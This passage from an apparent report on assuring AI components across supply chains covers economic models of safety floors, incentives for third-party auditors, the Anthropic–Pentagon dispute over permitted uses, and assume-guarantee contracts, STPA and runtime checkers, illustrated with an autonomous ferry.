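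- developer's payoff: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist's payoff: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

A regulator may start by announcing a minimum safety level, or floor, for either party or both. The two parties then bargain over δ, the developer invests, and the specialist invests last. Either party can walk away, in which case both get nothing. The example fixes δ at ½ to shorten the arithmetic and sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1.

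With no floors, the specialist earns half a unit for each unit of safety it adds. Each further improvement costs more than the last, and at a contribution of 0.25 the next small improvement costs as much as it earns. The specialist therefore adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives. The developer knows this and makes the same calculation, so it also contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each party's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

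Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.45. The product already exceeds this, but the rule changes what happens if the developer contributes nothing. Previously the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and the developer would have lost revenue. Under the rule, the specialist must reach 0.45 or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a small profit of 0.225 − 0.2025 = 0.0225. The developer then collects 0.225 without investing anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it had before, so it stops investing and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

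In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has that effect. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer does better by investing as before. A floor just above 0.375 lowers final safety the most, by almost a quarter.

Floors on both parties can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.28 and the specialist 0.56, each contributes 0.28, and both payoffs rise to about 0.202. The table also includes a stricter pair of floors from Laufer and colleagues' own example.

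| Floors | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2250 | 0.0225 |
| Developer 0.28, specialist 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.2016 | 0.2016 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Both parties gain from the floors, but they wouldn't invest that much without regulation, because the specialist moves last. Suppose they promise each other to reach 0.28 and 0.56, and the developer keeps its promise. The specialist can then stop at 0.53 and earn 0.2025, slightly more than the 0.2016 it would get by keeping its word. The developer is left with 0.1866, less than if it had never agreed to the plan. It can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount either. Regulation removes the temptation, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this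 may be one reason some companies openly call for it. A commercial contract could do the same if each party could verify the other's work, but that would be hard when neither can see inside the other's component.

The paper proves that for any fixed split of the revenue that gives both sides something, some weak floor backfires. A larger share for the developer widens the range of harmful floors and increases the loss of safety. If the two bargain over the split instead, a floor of 0.49 still reduces safety under several standard theories of how they would divide the revenue. The researchers also solved almost 50,000 versions of a game in which the parties invest in performance as well as safety, and again found both floors that backfire and floors that help everyone.

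However, stricter floors are not always better for the parties. In this example, a pair of floors above 0.75 and 1.5 would leave both parties with less than they had without regulation, and much higher floors would drive them out of the market.

This adds an economic reason to Cobbe and colleagues' objection to the draft EU AI Act. If Laufer and colleagues are right, holding only the downstream firm accountable may lead the developer to do less.

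### When the supplier's customers compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about weak rules. In its setting, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors can damage the agencies' reputations or lead to penalties for them. The provider isn't directly harmed, but it can charge more for a safer model.

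The provider first chooses how much safety training to pay for, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm then decides whether to pay for more safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. Each extra batch of training data reduces errors by less than the one before.

Each firm's target level of safety depends on how much errors cost it and how much training costs. If the provider's work falls short of the target, the firm makes up the difference. Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer errors has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

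The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Its training benefits every customer, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. If the firms pay by subscription and still do some training of their own, the provider invests roughly φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would be best for the industry. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well its general training data carries over to the firms' particular tasks. If both are ½, the provider invests about a quarter of the best amount. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more training, but each one negotiates alone.

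A floor on the firms has no effect in this model if it is below their own target. A higher floor makes them spend more, and the provider does not cut back in response. A floor on the provider doesn't reduce total safety either. Strict floors do lower profits, so firms might not use the provider's model, or the provider might leave the market. Tsoy also considers subsidies, which raise both safety and profits but must be funded by public money or taxes on the firms involved.

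Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. These two differences seem to explain most of the disagreement.

Whether the parties' interests conflict depends partly on when they settle the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they divide the revenue before the developer invests. Once the specialist has to meet the floor anyway, extra effort by the developer saves the specialist money but earns the developer nothing. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so if the provider's training spares an agency some of its own, the provider recovers part of that saving in the fee.

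The models also differ in what the customer would do without a rule. The specialist in the earlier model adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so a careless developer ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The floor protects the developer from that consequence. The firms in Tsoy's model make up any shortfall to reach their own target, so a floor below that target gives the provider no new protection. Competition may matter less here than expected, because it affects how high the firms set their target, but in Tsoy's approximation no firm's spending on safety depends on what its rivals spend.

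Both papers present models, and neither measures what any company spent on safety or how it responded to a rule. Both assume a regulator can measure and enforce safety, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Still, they suggest asking of a real project whether the supplier will earn anything from work it does after agreeing the price. A firm that sells boat-recognition software for a fixed sum is in much the same position as the developer who stopped investing. The integrator could make part of the payment depend on tests after delivery, and the maritime authority could set a minimum standard for the software as well as for the ferry.

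### Who pays the assessor

A minimum standard is of little use unless someone can tell whether the product meets it, which is usually the assessor's job. Assessors have interests too. DNV, for example, plans to classify vessels that it helps to develop. An assessor has a reason to be lenient if it depends on the client for its next contract, and a reason to conclude that the client needs more assurance work if it also sells that work.

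The best evidence on how much this matters comes from industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

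The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed suitable qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

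The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
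- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports agreed with the repeated readings.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. The gap between reported and actual violations was especially large for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

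The new arrangement made a false report of compliance 80% less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply selected more honest people. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

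The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The repeated readings probably apply best to AI. A second laboratory could rerun a random sample of the ferry's simulated crossings on the same version of the software. But an assessor also has to judge whether the simulated crossings represent the traffic on the river, and two competent people may honestly disagree about that. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might learn to give the expected answer.

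Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a standard report form, and one qualified auditor could replace another. A new kind of autonomous ferry may have only a few people able to assess it, some of whom will have worked for the companies involved. Gujarat's regulator could also close plants and often imposed penalties. More truthful reports on an AI system might change very little if nobody has the power to act on them.

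The ferry project could adopt a modest version. The maritime authority would choose the assessor from a short list, and applicants would pay a fixed fee into a fund that the authority controls. Another laboratory would repeat a sample of the tests without notice. It would be better not to give the authority's role to a municipality that had already promised the ferry to its residents, because it could pressure the assessor it pays, just as a supplier could.

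### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who decides on permitted uses

Better incentives for the assessor would do little to resolve a conflict over permitted use, where the parties may agree on the facts and still want different things. The clearest recent example is the dispute between a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, and an operator, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

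US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had a special version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one, but its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop these two.

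The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits. The company said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also said that giving up the limits would go against its founding purpose. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

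The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Its spokesman, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed more about who would make the final decision than about any planned operation.

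The Pentagon also worried about relying on Claude because Anthropic could change the model and its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which a senior official, Emil Michael, raised this concern and cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The questioning made Michael doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode had been a misunderstanding.

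Neither side could easily check on the other. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon could not fully predict how the model would behave. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" during the appeal.

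After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond before imposing penalties. The judge noted that the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to the deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The court said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

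On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law does not require a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

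Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law to cover sabotage and deception but not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).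 The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the full court acts.

The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute differ in how far testing could resolve them. The limit on autonomous warfare rested partly on a claim about reliability, so better test results could in principle have changed Anthropic's mind. The limit on surveillance depended more on what the law ought to allow, which no test of Claude would settle.

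The same two kinds of restriction could arise with the ferry. The developer of the boat-recognition software might forbid crossings at night because its cameras miss unlit boats, in which case the operator can add thermal cameras and ask for new tests. The developer might also forbid the operator to use the footage to identify passengers for the police. Tests can't resolve a disagreement about that, so the parties have to agree on it, leave it to the law or find different partners.

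They should have that conversation before the operator depends on the component. The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If a ferry operator fell out with its only supplier of boat-recognition software, it might have to suspend the service while it installed and tested a replacement, and it would be under pressure to keep using the old software in the meantime.

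## Agreeing what each component promises and depends on

Before parties depend on each other's components, they need a written statement of what each component will do and what conditions must hold for it to do so. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. McGeorge and Glomsrud call it an assurance contract when the parties use it to manage risk. The statement is a technical document, not a legal agreement, though a commercial contract can refer to it.

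### Assurance contracts and refinement

An assurance contract has the form K = (A, G), where A is a list of assumptions about the component's surroundings and G is a property the component guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever every assumption in A holds. If any assumption is false, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

For the ferry's boat-recognition software, the assumptions might be that it is not raining and that the camera lenses are clean. The guarantee might be that the software places every boat within 3 metres of its true position. An error of 20 metres on a wet day would not break this contract. The software's developer writes the assumptions and the guarantee, and has to answer for them.

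A component's surroundings include the weather, the river traffic and all the other components, so other components have to guarantee much of what it assumes. One statement refines another when it is strong enough to satisfy it, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true as well. For example, "accurate to within 2 metres" refines "accurate to within 3 metres", but not the other way round.

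Engineers can compare whole contracts in a similar way. According to Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, a contract K′ = (A′, G′) refines K = (A, G) when

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

Each letter stands for the set of behaviours that the statement allows. The guarantees must first be written so that they allow any behaviour when the assumptions fail. A component built to K′ works in every setting where K would apply, and does nothing there that K forbids. The integrator could therefore replace software accurate to 3 metres in dry weather with software accurate to 2 metres in dry weather and light rain.

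These contracts let a party work without seeing inside another's component. The developer of the planning software can design for positions that are accurate to 3 metres without knowing whether they come from cameras or radar. If every component satisfies its contract and every assumption is adequately supported, the guarantee for the whole system holds. Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add that the contracts protect trade secrets on both sides, since the integrator need not show its suppliers the design of the whole product either.

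The conclusion is only as reliable as the list of assumptions. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) name incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use as a recurrent cause of failure between manufacturers and suppliers. For example, a supplier may not know how often a neighbouring part fails, or that another program will be competing for the same computer. Writing the assumptions down exposes such problems while they are still cheap to fix. By their own assessment, companies that tried contracts in SPEEDS, a European research project, substantially improved their requirements.

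### From a stakeholder's concern to a set of contracts

McGeorge and Glomsrud's procedure, in outline, is as follows:

1. Choose a system level, such as the ferry, one of its components or the city's transport network. Treat everything else as its surroundings.
2. Turn each stakeholder's concern into a guarantee about how the system behaves.
3. For each guarantee, list the assumptions it needs.
4. Decide which components contribute to the guarantee, and write each contribution as a guarantee for that component.
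5. Link each component's assumptions to the guarantees or assumptions that should satisfy them.
6. Check every contract and every link.
7. Repeat at higher or lower levels as far as the project needs.

Some guarantees come from outside the system. For example, a city may require robotaxis to stay out of emergency lanes. Others concern a single component. If people worry that an AI component's training data exposes private information, that component needs its own privacy guarantee, even if the guarantee doesn't affect how the vehicle drives.

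Step 6 has two questions to answer. The first is whether a contract's guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true. Answering this usually takes someone who knows the component well. The second is whether the statement at one end of a link could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. Two firms can answer this together without showing each other any code, because they need only the two statements.

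A project can start at any level. The ferry team started with the main parts of the navigation system because it was least certain about them. A supplier can also write a contract for a component before it has a customer, and an integrator can later check whether that contract fits the system.

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) add a rule that helps when suppliers change. The system's contract should contain an assumption, and a separate link should connect the component's guarantee to that assumption, so that the system's guarantee never rests directly on the component's. If the integrator then buys thruster controls from another firm, it has to check the link again, but the argument for the system's own contract does not change. Each contract and each link later gets its own assurance module in the safety case.

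### The ferry's assumptions and guarantees

Glomsrud and colleagues published the contracts for avoiding collisions during a crossing. The table summarizes these contracts. In the table, "data" means position, speed, heading and course.

| Component or party | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Conditions in its surroundings, left for later work | Keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles |
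| Planning software | 1. It has a valid route and a safe minimum distance. 2. It receives the data and dimensions of all obstacles, to the agreed accuracy. 3. It receives the ferry's own data, to the agreed accuracy. 4. The dynamic positioning system brings the ferry to the desired state, to the agreed accuracy. | Takes over the ferry's guarantee. Provides the next setpoint to keep the ferry safe, allowing for inaccuracy in sensing and positioning |
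| Situational awareness software | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Provides the obstacle data and the ferry's own data, to the agreed accuracy |
| Dynamic positioning system | It receives a setpoint | Brings the ferry to the setpoint, to the agreed accuracy |
| Operator | None listed | Configures the ferry with a valid route and a safe minimum distance |

If a kayak crosses the ferry's path, the planning software guarantees that the ferry will keep its distance, but only under four assumptions that all depend on other parties. The operator has to satisfy assumption 1, the supplier of the situational awareness software assumptions 2 and 3, and the supplier of the dynamic positioning system assumption 4. Safe separation therefore depends on all four parties, and testing the planning software alone cannot establish it.

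Glomsrud and colleagues compare the planning software to the leader of an organisation, who is responsible for the result but delegates much of the work. The software has to allow for the limits of the components it relies on, including their accuracy, which is why its guarantee mentions inaccuracy in sensing and positioning.

The table is incomplete, and the team presents it as the result of examining one component, with the others to follow. It omits the supervisor on shore and any wind or current limits for the dynamic positioning system. It also sets no limit on the age of the data, which turns out to matter.

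### Finding the missing assumptions

The team found the planning software's assumptions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps: analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a model of who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur.

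A control action is a command, such as an order to slow down. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which one can be hazardous:

- the controller does not give a command that safety requires
- it gives an unsafe command
- it gives a potentially safe command too early or too late
- it stops a command too soon or applies it for too long

Analysts write down what gives the command, the type of error, the command itself and the context. For example, in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a computer provides a shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving. The context is essential because the same command is harmless when the vehicle has stopped.

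The analysts then look for reasons why a controller would do this. A common one is that the controller relies on a false assumption about the world. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during the descent, which produces a signal that the craft has touched down. The computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air and the craft crashes. The computer responded correctly to the signal it received. The computer's contract would have had to include the assumption that a touchdown signal occurs only on the ground, and the engineers who built the legs could have pointed out that this was false.

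For the ferry, the team looked at the setpoints that the planning software gives to the dynamic positioning system. The software might provide no setpoint, or one with the wrong speed, position or heading. The possible causes led to the contracts in the table:

- A wrong instruction from above, such as an invalid route, became assumption 1.
- Wrong information about obstacles or about the ferry itself became assumptions 2 and 3, with matching guarantees for the situational awareness software.
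- A failure to carry out the command accurately became assumption 4, with a matching guarantee for the dynamic positioning system.
- A fault within the planning software did not become an assumption, because no other party can prevent it. It needs a separate analysis of that software.

The same method can fill one of the gaps in the table. Suppose the planning software is too late in ordering the ferry to slow down, because the data show where the kayak was two seconds ago. A kayak moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time, so a position that was accurate when the camera recorded it is 4 metres out. The planning software needs a further assumption about the age of the data, and the supplier needs to give a matching guarantee.

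STPA cannot prove that the list of assumptions is complete. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that establishing completeness takes strong knowledge of the technology inside the system. Other parties can therefore rely on a component without examining its internals only if its developer has searched thoroughly for the assumptions it depends on. The developer's interests may also affect what it finds, because a short list makes the component look more useful before a sale and a long one gives the developer more excuses after an accident. It is best to agree the list before the sale and have someone other than the developer review it.

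### A worked example: 3 metres in the sun, 5 in the rain

The numbers in this example are invented. The operator wants the ferry to stay at least 10 metres from other boats. The planning software assumes that obstacle positions are accurate to within 3 metres, and it allows another metre for all other errors. It therefore keeps the ferry 14 metres from the calculated positions of other boats.

The sensing supplier guarantees an error of at most 3 metres in clear weather and 5 metres in rain. The guarantee satisfies the planning software's assumption in clear weather but not in rain. If the error is 5 metres, the ferry could be as close as 14 − 5 − 1 = 8 metres to a kayak, even though each component satisfies its contract.

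McGeorge and Glomsrud describe closing such a gap either by improving the component that provides the guarantee or by relaxing the assumption of the component that depends on it, which usually means changing something else. Here the parties could buy better sensors, widen the margin or stop the service in rain. Suppose the ferry runs for 4,000 hours a year, 600 of them in rain, and earns €100 an hour. With a wider margin, it waits for other boats more often and completes 10% fewer crossings while that margin applies.

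| Remedy | Change to the contracts | Cost over five years | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | The supplier guarantees 3 metres in rain as well | €90,000 for sensors and tests | Supplier, unless the integrator agrees to a higher price |
| Wider margin in rain | The planning software assumes 5 metres in rain and keeps 16 metres away | €20,000 for changes and tests, €30,000 in lost income | Integrator for the changes, operator for the lost income |
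| Wider margin at all times | The planning software always assumes 5 metres | €5,000 for changes and tests, €200,000 in lost income | Integrator for the changes, operator for the lost income |
| No service in rain | The ferry's contract assumes dry weather | €300,000 in lost income | Operator, and passengers who have to walk round |

The wider margin in rain is the cheapest remedy overall, at €50,000, but the parties may not choose it. The operator would prefer better sensors, for which it pays nothing. The supplier would prefer any other remedy, and the integrator might be content for the ferry to stay at the quay. Sharing the cost could lead them to agree on the wider margin. The best choice also depends on the route. If the ferry earned €300 an hour, the wider margin in rain would cost €110,000 and better sensors would be cheaper.

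The route also limits how wide a margin the ferry can keep. Suppose two moored boats leave 30 metres of open water in addition to the ferry's own width. The ferry can pass between them with 14 metres on each side, but not with 16. Requiring the wider margin in rain would mean suspending the service in rain whenever both boats were there.

Two of the remedies, keeping a wider margin only in rain and stopping only in rain, also create a new dependency, because someone has to guarantee that the ferry will recognise rain in time, even if a shower begins halfway across. The rain gauge then needs a contract, and the ferry needs a safe way to finish the crossing. The other two remedies avoid this dependency, which may justify some of their extra cost.

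### What changes when the component uses AI

In the example, the supplier guaranteed an error of at most 3 metres. No supplier of image-recognition software could honestly promise that for every image, so a realistic guarantee would be statistical, such as "within 3 metres in 99.9% of images".

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 1,200 during a two-minute crossing, so at that rate an average of 1.2 of them will have a larger error. If the bad images are scattered, the planning software can compare each one with its neighbours and smooth out the error. If they come one after another, the ferry may steer by a false position for several seconds. A percentage alone doesn't distinguish these cases. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) cites a more useful limit from a study of missing sensor readings, in which no more than k are missing out of any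 m in a row. The ferry's contract could limit large errors in the same way.

Statistical guarantees are also harder to combine. If the sensing, the planning and the thruster control each fail to keep their guarantee in at most one crossing in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most three in 1,000, whether or not the failures are related. But if two sensors each miss a kayak once in 1,000 crossings, both may miss it more often than once in a million, because heavy rain may blind them together. A failure rate measured on dry days is a poor guide to the rate on wet days. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a probabilistic guarantee must keep its assumptions, including those about the inputs, when engineers combine it with others.

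Nobody can write a full specification for recognising a kayak, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts" instead. A perception contract gives a range of outputs that the software might produce for each true state of the world. If a kayak is 20 metres away, for example, the range might be 17 to 23 metres. Engineers have to show that the range covers what the software reports, at least in some of its operating conditions. They can then try to prove that the whole system stays safe for every value in the range, for instance that a car does not leave its lane. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) points out that the proof assumes a limit on the software's error, so it gives no assurance when the error exceeds that limit.

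The operating conditions are hard to specify too. A common assumption is that the data the system receives in use resemble its training and calibration data. On the ferry, neither the developer nor the operator can check this alone, because the developer knows what is in its images and the operator knows what is on the river. "Rain" may also be the wrong category, because low sun on the water could cause more errors than a steady downpour.

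Researchers often leave such conditions unstated. Li and colleagues examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems in which software controls physical equipment, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. When they labelled the assumptions by subject, about 54% of the labels concerned the mathematical model of the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Few papers stated assumptions about neural networks, even where they used them. Commercial contracts may be better or worse than these academic papers, but a supplier that copies a guarantee from the literature may well leave out the same conditions.

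*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating confidence in the guarantee separately for each situation. The developer would give one estimate for clear weather, one for rain and one for fog, and state how uncertain each is. Another component's contract could then use these estimates as evidence for its own assumptions. The paper tries this on individual components and leaves chains of them to future work, so it does not yet show that the method would work for the whole chain from the ferry's cameras to its thrusters.

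An integrator has even fewer guarantees to rely on when a component is a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that for many tasks people give such models, it is hard to specify a correct answer or check for one. Suppose the ferry's integrator uses a language model to summarise harbour radio messages for the shore supervisor. The model's provider might guarantee its response time and availability, but is unlikely to guarantee that a summary will never leave out a warning about a drifting barge, because the provider has never seen the harbour's messages.

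Further training doesn't fully solve this. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a language model has a huge number of rare defects, so training and careful instructions are bound to miss some. The integrator could test the model on the harbour's messages and write a guarantee for that one task, but it would then be the one responsible for that guarantee. Or it could show the supervisor the original messages beside the summary, so that safety depends less on the model.

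### Putting a simpler checker around the AI

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) recommend a similar approach for machinery, distinguishing between making an AI component safe and using it safely. For example, a car can use AI to follow traffic smoothly while radar and a few simple rules prevent collisions. The AI can then drive badly without causing a crash, so its developer has to guarantee much less.

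Some systems already have an independent safety function that can stop the machine. Adding AI then mainly affects reliability, because bad decisions by the AI trigger unnecessary stops. If there is no such function, engineers can add a monitor that watches the state of the system, and keep a conventional controller as a fallback. They then have to show three things:

- The monitor notices that the system is leaving its permitted limits, and hands over control before the situation becomes unsafe.
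- The fallback controller can keep the system safe from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the fallback controller to fail.

On the ferry, the checker could be a short-range radar that makes the ferry stop if anything comes too close. Suppose the ferry travels at 2 metres per second, takes one second to react and then slows by 0.2 metres per second every second. It needs 11 seconds to stop and travels 12 metres in that time, 2 while reacting and 10 while slowing. To guarantee that the ferry stays 10 metres from a moored boat, the radar has to trigger the stop when the boat is 22 metres ahead, plus an allowance for radar error.

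A kayak moving towards the ferry at 2 metres per second covers another 22 metres in those 11 seconds, so the radar has to react at 44 metres. For a motorboat at 5 metres per second, it has to react at 77 metres, and even then the motorboat can keep coming after the ferry has stopped. On a busy river, a radar that reacts at these distances would stop the ferry constantly. Winther and Fredriksen warn that the approach depends on how fast the system can change state. Here it also depends on how fast the other boats are moving.

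A simple checker can therefore support a weaker guarantee, such as that the ferry will not run into a stationary object the radar can detect. That is still useful because it covers some of the worst errors the boat-recognition software could make. But the guarantee of a safe distance from moving boats still depends on the AI.

The integrator also has to buy and test the checker, and the operator loses time to false alarms, so someone may be tempted to switch it off. Uber switched off the Volvo's own braking system before the Tempe crash, though for a different reason. Winther and Fredriksen point out that if a monitor screens the AI's individual decisions, it will sometimes reject one that is better than anything a conventional program would choose. Monitoring the state of the whole system instead gives the AI more freedom, provided there is enough time to intervene.

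Some tasks have no simple checker. A swimmer's head may be too small for the ferry's radar to detect among the waves, so the checker might also need image recognition. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this for perception, and recommend that the checker's AI differ from the AI it checks. The parties then have to show that the two are unlikely to fail at the same time, which would be hard if both depended on cameras with rain on the lenses.

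How well a general-purpose model's output can be checked depends on the task. Conventional software can check a proposed timetable for clashes, even if producing a good one requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest running a model several times with slightly different inputs to look for problems such as bias. Neither method would reveal every important omission from a summary of radio messages.

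Where no checker is adequate, the parties can sometimes change the system's surroundings. Winther and Fredriksen suggest laying a cable in the road that a car can follow without AI. Similarly, a city could use floating barriers to keep kayaks out of the ferry's path. The burden then falls on the city and the kayakers, neither of whom sells or runs the ferry. If that is also unacceptable, the parties must either prove much more about the AI or restrict what the ferry does.

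### How assurance contracts fail

A contract can look complete even though the parties have not agreed what its most important terms mean. The ferry's published contracts use the phrase "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" six times without giving a figure. This is reasonable in a research project, where the figure may depend on tests that have not yet been run. It would be dangerous in a finished product, because the guarantee and the assumption use the same words and so appear to match, even if the supplier means an average error of 3 metres and the integrator means a maximum error of 3 metres.

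Even with a figure, they may be measuring different things. If the supplier reports the position of the middle of a 5-metre kayak and the planning software takes this as its nearest point, the ferry could pass 2.5 metres closer than anyone intended. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore warns that contracts are not enough if information changes its meaning as it passes between components. A more useful guarantee, again with invented numbers, would be:

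*In daylight, with less than 2 millimetres of rain an hour, the software reports the nearest point of every boat within 80 metres. The error is at most 3 metres in 99.9% of images and never exceeds this for more than five images in a row. The data are at most half a second old.*

Glomsrud and colleagues say that guarantees need to be exact and quantitative enough to test. Software can then help find inconsistencies. *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (2023), an earlier study of an autonomous passenger ferry, uses contracts written in the language of Z3, a program that checks logical statements. Z3 can confirm that a guaranteed figure meets a required one, but not that the cameras achieve the guaranteed figure.

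Another common failure is to leave nobody responsible for an assumption. The situational awareness software relies on assumptions about the properties and behaviour of obstacles at the location, but no supplier can guarantee how kayakers will behave. The parties should name someone to check each such assumption, say how often, and agree what to do if it proves false. On the ferry this would probably be the operator, who would notice if a school started teaching children to paddleboard beside the landing stage. The developer would have to say in advance which changes matter, because the operator cannot know whether the software recognises paddleboards.

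A supplier may also write a guarantee that meets the formal rules but is useless to the customer. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a system needs a part that works for inputs of 2 or more. The original contract accepts any input x of 0 or more and guarantees an output of 2x. A revised contract accepts any input of −5 or more and guarantees both an output of 2x and that x is less than 1. By the formal definition, the revised contract refines the original because its assumptions are weaker and its guarantee is stronger. But no part can meet that guarantee for an input of 2 or more, so no part built to the revised contract will work in the system.

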